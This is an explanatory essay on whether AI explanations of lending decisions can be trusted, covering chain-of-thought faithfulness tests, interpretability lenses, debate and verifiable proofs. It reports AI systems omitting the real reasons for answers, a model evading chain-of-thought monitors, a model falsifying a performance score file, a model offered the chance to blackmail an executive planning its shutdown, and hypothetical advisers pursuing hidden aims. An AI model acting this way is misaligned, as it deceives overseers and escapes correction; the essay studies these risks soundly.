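### What the methods are good for

Even Bordt and colleagues think post hoc methods are useful for finding faults in a model when everyone involved wants to find them. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly treat explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

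Suppose the bank's validator runs SHAP on 10,000 past applications and finds that the file's reference number is the fifth most important input, when it shouldn't matter. Perhaps each branch has its own block of numbers, and the network has learned which branches had the most defaults. He can swap the reference numbers among 500 files and run the network again. If the estimates change, the network is using the reference numbers, which is a fault whether or not SHAP was right to rank them fifth.

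With hundreds of inputs, he can't test every combination this way, so an attribution method can help him decide where to start. But he shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that the network is sound, because Bilodeau and colleagues show that an input can get a share of zero and still affect the output.

The bank needs more than a lead when it writes to the joinery firm, because the owner will act on the letter and can't check it. The bank could use SHAP to list candidates and then test each one on the network. It might replace the firm's month-end balances with those of a typical firm that barely passed and find that the estimate falls from 12% to 7%. If replacing the debts instead lowers it only to 10%, the bank has good grounds for listing the balances first. To catch factors that matter only in combination, it would also have to replace them two at a time. Ten factors would require 10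 single tests and 45 paired tests, which a computer can finish almost instantly. The bank would still need a rule for when a joint effect belongs in the letter, and it should write that rule down before it refuses anyone.

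## Whether a language model's stated reasons match what produced its advice

Suppose the joinery firm's bank replaces its network with a language model. The model reads the firm's accounts, recommends refusal and writes a memo citing debts that are high for the firm's sales and cash that runs low every month. The credit officer can understand this memo without knowing about reference groups, and she can ask follow-up questions. But the model could have written an equally convincing memo even if something else in the file had produced the recommendation.

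### Why fluent reasons may be false

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text. In some of that text, people explain decisions, so the model learns what they usually write in a credit memo about a firm with high debts. Developers then train the model on its own answers, rewarding those that people or automatic graders prefer and, in subjects such as mathematics, those that reach the right result. Nobody compares the stated reasons with the calculation inside the model at either stage, because nobody has a readable record of that calculation. A memo that gives the firm's debts as the reason for its advice therefore earns the same reward whether or not the debts affected that advice.

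A chain of thought, the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, is more likely to reflect how the model reached its recommendation than a memo it writes afterwards. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can influence the recommendation. But the model also does a lot of computation between words, which may determine the recommendation before the model writes any of the steps that seem to lead to it.

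In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models' answers depend on their written chains of thought by cutting the chains short or adding mistakes to them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models could still reach the correct answer. So the answer didn't always depend on the written reasoning. That reasoning could still be true, since a person can also write out an argument for something she saw at once.

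### Planting a cue

The bank's validator can test the memos without looking inside the model. He runs a file through the model and gets a refusal. Then he adds a line in which the branch manager vouches for the owner, and runs the file again. If the model now recommends approval and the memo cites only growing sales, the memo has left out what changed the recommendation.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, and wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

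Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the main results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a bank shouldn't take length as a sign of candour. When training led models to exploit the hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

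Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five made the models switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Young had Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judge whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

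By this measure, 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably better. It also depended on the type of hint and on who was judging:

| Hint in the question | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to a second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
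| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counted any chain of thought that contained telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, as an admission, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. This explains why the results for the professor are so far apart. A model might write that the professor favours C and then give some unrelated chemistry as its reason for choosing C. The second method counts this as an admission, but the first may not.

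The top row could matter for appeals. If the owner asks the bank to reconsider his application and the file contains the model's earlier recommendation to refuse it, the model may repeat that recommendation and present it as a fresh assessment. The bank could avoid this by removing the earlier recommendation from the file.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the provider may have updated the model between the tests. A bank therefore can't treat a published faithfulness score as a fixed property of the model.

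Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but this seems too strong, because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Still, a credit officer who sees only the final memo may miss something that appears in the chain of thought.

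*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for false reasoning without planting cues, by checking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model was probably inclined to say "yes" before it wrote either. Reasoning models still did this, but less than older models.

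### Predicting the next recommendation

Cue tests only work on models that fall for the cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests will become less informative as models improve, and they quote Anthropic's admission that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The hints in Young's study still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.)

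Mayne and colleagues propose a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, they gave a model a description of a patient and recorded its diagnosis and explanation. They then took a second real patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in no more than two facts. Another language model predicted what diagnosis the first model would give this second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

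They measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% of the time with it, the explanation raises accuracy by 6 of the 20 percentage points available, or 30% of the possible gain.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. The gain averaged 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. A gain of 100% was impossible because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and even a perfect predictor would have reached only 77.8%.

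This is good evidence that the explanations are informative, but most of that information may not come from the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gains were still 28% to 33%. A model's own explanation was better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So a credit officer reading a memo on the joinery firm would mostly learn what any competent model would write about a firm like this, and a little about what influenced this model's recommendation.

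Roughly 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

A lender would have a similar worry if its model refused one firm "because debts exceed half of yearly sales" and then approved another with the same ratio of debt to sales. At a rate of 6%, 600 of every 10,000 memos a bank produced would mislead people about how the model treats similar firms. This estimate is rough because nobody ran the test on loan memos, and the predictors were language models rather than credit officers. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes the average case, and that the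 models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

### Explanation or warning sign

In 2025 Fazl Barez and colleagues argued that a chain of thought isn't an explanation of a model's answer. A network does many calculations in parallel, while text sets out one step after another. A chain of thought can also contain a mistaken step and still end in the right answer, which suggests that the model reached the answer some other way. They said no one should rely on such text in high-stakes decisions without checking it against what happens inside the model.

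Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and universities took a more hopeful view the same year. They pointed out that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing the next word, so on hard problems it often needs to write down intermediate results, much as people need paper for long division. If a model has to work out a harmful plan in words, someone can read them. Korbak and colleagues accepted that the text is incomplete and sometimes false, but thought it was still worth reading for signs of trouble.

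The two papers are largely compatible. Barez and colleagues are right about refusal letters, which have to give the true reasons for one decision. A method that leaves out the decisive factor in a quarter of cases isn't good enough for that. Someone watching for a hidden aim can tolerate far more omissions. Suppose an adviser favours its vendor's bank, and its chain of thought reveals this 40% of the time. Over ten independent recommendations, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. But if the adviser never writes it down, even ten thousand chains of thought won't reveal it. Finding something suspicious is therefore much stronger evidence of a hidden aim than finding nothing is evidence that there isn't one.

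Korbak and colleagues also warned that this opportunity could disappear. If developers punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning without words. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several of his colleagues co-wrote the paper, which called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile."

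OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

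OpenAI had little to gain from publishing this, which makes it more believable. But it doesn't show that Astra misleads its users. OpenAI relied largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. By OpenAI's account the newer model behaves better, but its chain of thought gives the bank's treasurer less reason to believe that.

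The next models' reasoning could be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which the model can pass its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard to keep chains of thought readable.

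### How a model adds 36 and 59

Barez and colleagues want people to check stated reasons against a model's internals, and researchers have begun to do this. A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one thing. Researchers therefore train a second program to rewrite the list as a combination of learned features. Each feature tends to activate for something people can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the end of a line of text.

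An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the next word. It might show that a feature for "Texas" strengthened one for "Austin". To check a link like this, researchers suppress the first feature and see whether the second weakens and the answer changes.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the total as roughly 36 plus something near 60. The other used only the last digits and produced a 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. If the rough estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

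When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. The graph did not show this method. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to do addition by whatever method produced correct answers.

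Two neuroscientists compare this with human choice blindness in a set of invited commentaries on later Anthropic research (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In the swapped-photograph experiment, people also explained choices they hadn't made.

The model's account still proves that the answer is 95, even though it is a false explanation of how the model got there. Someone who only wants the right total can check the carrying and ignore the graph, and the same goes for any argument that people can check on its own merits. But an American bank couldn't use a textbook account of this kind in a refusal letter.

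Attribution graphs are far from practical for lenders. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Reading a graph could take a person hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file runs to thousands. The features also come from a second program that only approximates the original model, so part of the calculation remains hidden.

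### The words a model is ready to write

The Anthropic group behind the addition study published a simpler method in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal activity that makes a model more likely to write a particular word, either next or later on. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

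h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would alter h_final. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand varied prompts to remove the peculiarities of any one text. To read the model's activity in a new case, they multiply h_ℓ by this average, J_ℓ, and then apply the model's usual step for turning its last layer into words. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is in a position to write, even if it never writes them. They call the method the Jacobian lens because a table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian.

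For example, they gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6", so the model was using the pattern to get the answer. On 50 questions like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

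The lens can also follow longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. If the model had said it did the steps in that order, it would have been right. But the addition example suggests that it may still have done each step in a way it couldn't describe.

The patterns that the lens picks out made up at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. Small patterns can have large effects, so this doesn't mean that they account for at most 10% of the calculation. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal pattern for each item into the part that the lens captures, about 6% or 7% of the pattern's variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely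 answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. No one knows what share of a whole calculation the lens recovers.

The lens clearly misses a lot, though. In another experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the language was French when asked to name it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do that. It was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, but in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

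Perhaps the most important limit for a bank is that the lens could miss the reason for a loan decision. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the patterns the lens shows were removed, the model could do almost no multi-step reasoning, but it classified the mood of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sorting loan files into "approve" and "refuse" might be more like classifying moods than like multi-step reasoning. The model could then mark firms down for their owners' clumsy English without the lens ever showing "clumsy" or "English".

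The lens also works only for concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one. "Debt" probably qualifies, but "debts above half of yearly sales" doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues found that number words were among the hardest concepts to swap, so the method may be less useful for financial accounts.

The lens looks more promising as a way to notice hidden aims. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that held the score. While the model typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model didn't attempt blackmail, but before it wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the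 patterns connected with being in a test, the model sometimes did attempt blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in the same commentaries that he reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest what auditors should investigate. Attribution methods can play a similar role for the bank's validator.

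Researchers are also training language models to describe a model's internal activity in words. An activation oracle receives the activity of another model and answers questions about it, such as whether the model is pursuing a goal it hasn't mentioned. A natural language autoencoder turns the activity into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone, so a description that leaves out too much should produce a poor copy. These methods could capture ideas that don't fit into one word. But the model that writes the descriptions is itself opaque and can write fluently even when it is wrong, so its descriptions need checking too. Researchers can start by testing whether it finds secrets they have planted in a model, though it might not do as well with secrets nobody planted.

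### What a bank can get from a model it rents

Most of these methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity. A bank that rents a language model normally sends text to the provider and gets text back, sometimes with probabilities for individual words. Some providers include the full chain of thought, while others summarize or withhold it. A summary is even less direct evidence of how the model produced its advice than the chain of thought itself, because another model may have written it.

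Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms generally can't afford to build their own language models, and that providers may have commercial reasons for being reluctant to explain theirs. In the EU, a code of practice for providers includes a documentation form, which helps a little, but a general description of the model doesn't explain why it recommended refusing the joinery firm. Supervisors haven't agreed on what to do about this. Japan's supervisor allows validators to work with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a firm must not consider an outside model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. If the central bank enforced this strictly, no bank there could use large language models, since even their developers don't fully understand them.

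The bank could ask the provider to examine the model's internals and report the results, but it would depend on the provider's account of its own product. Or it could run a model with public weights on its own computers and use the Jacobian lens to look at the words behind a recommendation. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and Nanda found that as few as ten short prompts were enough to set it up. The bank would need specialists to interpret the words, though, and the model might be less capable than the best one for rent.

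A bank that rents its model can still test the stated reasons from outside. The validator could plant cues in a few hundred old files, including remarks like those in real files, such as a branch manager's opinion or the result of an earlier application. He could also run Mayne's test with people. The bank would pick 500 pairs of past applications that differ in one or two facts, show credit officers the model's recommendation on the first of each pair, and ask them to predict its recommendation on the second, with and without the memo. If the memos don't make the predictions more accurate, the officers aren't learning how the model decides from the memos.

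To check a single refusal, the bank can change the fact the memo cites and run the file again, as it could with the network, but it has to do this repeatedly because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the model recommends refusing the joinery firm in 19 of 20 runs. If lowering the debts in the file to a typical level reduces this to 5 of 20, the debts clearly mattered. If the model still recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs, the memo probably gives the wrong reason, or at least not the only one that was enough for a refusal. The bank shouldn't cite the debts in its letter until it knows which.

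An institution would have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model, and it may not always know when that happens. Young could only guess whether the DeepSeek-R1 he rented in 2026 was the same model Chen and colleagues had tested a year earlier.

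## Whether advice can be checked without knowing how the model reached it

The language model's textbook account of adding 36 and 59 was a sound argument for the answer, even though it misdescribed how the model had added the numbers. An institution that can't get faithful explanations from its adviser might therefore ask for arguments that its own staff can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls this "verifiability without transparency". The reviewer accepts or rejects a claim by checking its consequences or the steps that support it, without seeing anything inside the model.

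How well an institution can check advice without knowing how the model reached it depends on what the advice claims. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but nobody can check today whether a five-year strategy will work.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks that it does. If the program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a professor wrote it or a model guessed it.

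On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest themselves. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error ruined the argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

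A Lean proof can be correct even when the written argument it was translated from is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted it might have believed that the written argument was right.

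Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five, which makes it weaker. The theorem itself probably holds. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But an engineer who used the four-derivative bound from the paper would be relying on a result that Lean hadn't checked.

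People also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Mathematicians have had long practice at this, but a bank has no ready-made formal statement of "this firm should get a loan" and would have to write one.

### Decisions that a logic solver derives

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model reads the text, and a separate program called a logic solver makes the decision.

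The language model first breaks the trial's written criteria into separate conditions, such as "has stage IV cancer", then looks for each one in the patient's record. If the record shows whether the patient meets the condition, the model marks it as observed. If the record doesn't mention it, a policy may supply a default, such as assuming that the patient doesn't have a disease nobody has recorded, and the model marks the condition as imputed. If there is no default, the condition stays unresolved.

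The solver takes the observed and imputed values as given and checks whether any values for the unresolved conditions would satisfy all the trial's requirements together. If so, the patient is eligible. VERDICT lists the values the solver assumed, so that a doctor can order the missing tests or overrule the assumptions. The solver then looks for the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision, which VERDICT reports as "pivotal conditions". The language model then turns these results into a note for the doctor.

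On 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT was right 90.2% of the time with GPT-4.1, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used the language model alone. On a second set of 363 pairs, it was right 83.8% of the time with GPT-5-mini, compared with 73% for an earlier system that also used a solver, so adding a solver doesn't guarantee accuracy. The patient records were synthetic. A panel of language models labeled the first set, and a clinician checked a sample of the labels.

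The systems that relied on a language model alone did much worse at following rules and at saying what would change their decisions. Given explicit rules for missing information, they reached the required decision in only 65% to 68% of cases, rising to 71% to 81% when software picked out the right rule for each condition. In another test, researchers edited the records of rejected patients to remove the stated grounds for rejection. The systems reversed 27% to 65% of their decisions, depending on the system. These figures are rough because a clinician found only about 80% of the edits valid, but many patients would still have been turned away after fixing the stated problem.

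VERDICT can't fail in this way if the language model translates the trial and the record correctly, because the solver computes the decision and the pivotal conditions from the same formulas. The translation can still be wrong. Of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the official labels in the second set, 10 came from misread criteria and 31 from assumptions about missing information. That is fairly encouraging because a doctor can see those assumptions in the note.

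### The joinery firm's loan as a set of rules

Suppose the joinery firm has yearly sales of €1 million and debts of €580,000, and its bank has written five rules that a borrower must meet. A language model reads the file and fills in the table:

| Rule | What the file shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No missed loan payment in two years | None missed | Observed |
| Debts at most half of yearly sales | 58% | Observed |
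| Month-end balance covers a week's costs, or wages explain why not | Wages explain it | Observed |
| Largest customer is solvent | Nothing, and the bank's default is yes | Imputed |
| Insurer will cover the new machine | Nothing, and the bank has no default | Unresolved |

The solver refuses the loan because of the owner's debts. The only pivotal condition is that debts come down to half of yearly sales, so the bank can tell him that he would qualify with €80,000 less debt if his insurer covers the machine. The rule about debts produced the decision, so this is the real reason for the refusal, and people can check it.

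The credit officer also sees that the bank's default setting treated the largest customer as solvent. She knows the customer has gone bankrupt, so she corrects that line and runs the solver again. Now two conditions have to change before the firm can borrow.

As with a scorecard that a language model fills in, she still has to check the figures against the accounts, and the bank misses any pattern that its rules don't cover. The solver shows only that the refusal follows from the rules, not that half of yearly sales is a sensible limit.

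### Claims that cite a source

Suppose an AI adviser writes a memo with 40 figures, each linked to a page in a firm's accounts. A credit officer can check any figure without knowing how the model works, but she may not have time to check them all.

Zhang and colleagues show that if a claim must meet several requirements and fails at least one, a check chosen at random has a known chance of finding the fault, whatever the model writes in reply. If one of the 40 figures is wrong, ten random checks will find it only a quarter of the time. If eight are wrong, ten checks will find at least one about 92% of the time. The officer should choose the figures at random instead of asking the model which ones matter, because its answer could steer her towards the correct ones.

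More checks aren't always better, because the person checking a memo can make mistakes too. If she misreads a correct figure 2% of the time and rejects the memo at the first apparent error, she will reject a flawless memo 18% of the time with ten checks and 55% of the time with forty. Looking twice at each apparent error would prevent many of these mistakes.

The theory covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Each institution also has to work out how often its own checks miss a fault. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model did the checking. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how well a credit officer would do at checking.

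### Forecasts and strategies

Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising a central bank to raise interest rates by half a percentage point. It claims that prices for services rose by 4% last year, that wages usually rise before prices do, and that households will spend less if borrowing costs more. An economist can look up the first claim in a minute. She can test the second against past data, though the answer may depend on which years she uses. The third is a prediction, which she can't check until after the bank has set the rate.

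Even if all three claims are true, somebody still has to judge whether lower inflation is worth the job losses that higher rates may cause. No solver can settle that unless the bank first decides how much inflation and jobs each matter. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to make arguments that a less capable judge can assess more easily.

### Training a model to write for its checker

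In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a language model to solve school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes than they did with solutions from before the training.

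The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In each new round, the verifier trains on the prover's latest misleading solutions.

Over the rounds, people got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They got worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky ones, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by finding the answer by any method and then writing a separate proof for people to check.

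This is an old result on easy problems, and the method needed an answer key, which a central bank doesn't have for interest rates. The size of the gap between the models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but failed when it had a ten-thousandth or an equal amount. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, a reviewer might be unable to check the advice of a far more capable adviser.

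### Letting two models argue

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Suppose the case for selling the bank's bonds rests on ten claims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. The treasurer, as judge, could not check them all, but the opposing model picks one claim to dispute at each level, so she has to check only the one they reach at the bottom.

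*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge who can solve only problems that take little time could in principle use debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. It argues that research should pay more attention to learning, since a model has to learn to produce the arguments used in a debate.

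Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues summarise several in which judges were more accurate with debate than when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. But Kirchner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which debate didn't help people who had little time. They also point out that many of the tests used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't, so a debater could often win with a quotation. Those tests differ from the case of the bank's treasurer, who has the documents but lacks the ability to assess them.

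*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a case closer to her situation, in which a weaker judge grades a stronger model's answer, and finds that debate helps. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the system under review became stronger.

The main theoretical difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can write a long argument that contains a flaw nobody can locate. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each looks 99.9% certain, the chance that all of them hold is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is probably wrong but can't tell the judge which step is at fault. A sound argument of the same length might look the same to the judge.

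Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument isn't stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance that the whole argument holds from 37% to 90%.

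*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees. It meets a stricter standard, under which honesty must be a debater's best strategy whatever its opponent does. These guarantees are theorems about idealised debaters, so a bank would still need evidence that real models and tired treasurers behave enough like those debaters.

### What a sound argument can leave out

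OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Those failures matter for judging how good the model is, but they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

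The argument for a forecast can be misleading if it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose an adviser tries 200 useless rules for predicting interest rates on past data. If a useless rule passes the test one time in twenty, about ten will pass. The adviser could present the best one with accurate figures, and an economist who checked every figure would find nothing wrong unless she knew about the other 199 rules.

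A memo can also leave out alternatives. The adviser might prove that selling the bonds would protect the bank from rising interest rates but not mention a contract that would do so more cheaply. The treasurer could name two alternatives herself and ask for the best case for each, or rely on an opposing model to suggest others. But if the adviser and the opposing model are copies of the same model, both may overlook the same option.

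Checking an argument also doesn't reveal a hidden aim, such as that of the adviser that always favoured its vendor's bank. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can be honest, follow the rules and still reveal information it shouldn't through what it writes. An adviser can also serve a hidden aim by choosing which cases to argue. Suppose the bank lets its adviser pick 50 of 1,000 loan files to put forward for approval, and 300 of the firms meet every rule. The adviser could pick 50 qualifying firms that all use its vendor's accounting software, and each memo would survive any check. The bank would notice only if it compared those 50 with the other 250 qualifying firms. It could avoid the problem by choosing the files itself.

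## Whether explanations lead institutions to better decisions

A credit officer can catch a mistake in an adviser's reasons only if she reads them closely. Many experiments have tested whether people do this, usually by giving one group an AI system's advice and another the same advice with an explanation. Explanations have mostly helped less than their designers hoped.

### Following right advice and overruling wrong advice

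Appropriate reliance has two parts, following the adviser when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Schemmer and Kühl (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure them separately. Each person answers alone first, then sees the advice and may change her answer:

right advice accepted = cases where she switched to the right answer ÷ cases where she started out wrong and the adviser was right

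wrong advice resisted = cases where she kept her right answer ÷ cases where she started out right and the adviser was wrong

Suppose a credit officer judges 200 old loan files, then sees the adviser's verdicts and can change her mind. In 40 files she is wrong at first and the adviser is right. She changes her mind in 24 of them, so she accepts 60% of the correct advice. In another 20 she is right at first and the adviser is wrong. She keeps her judgment in 14 of them, so she resists 70% of the wrong advice. If she always followed the adviser, she would accept 100% of the correct advice and resist 0% of the wrong advice.

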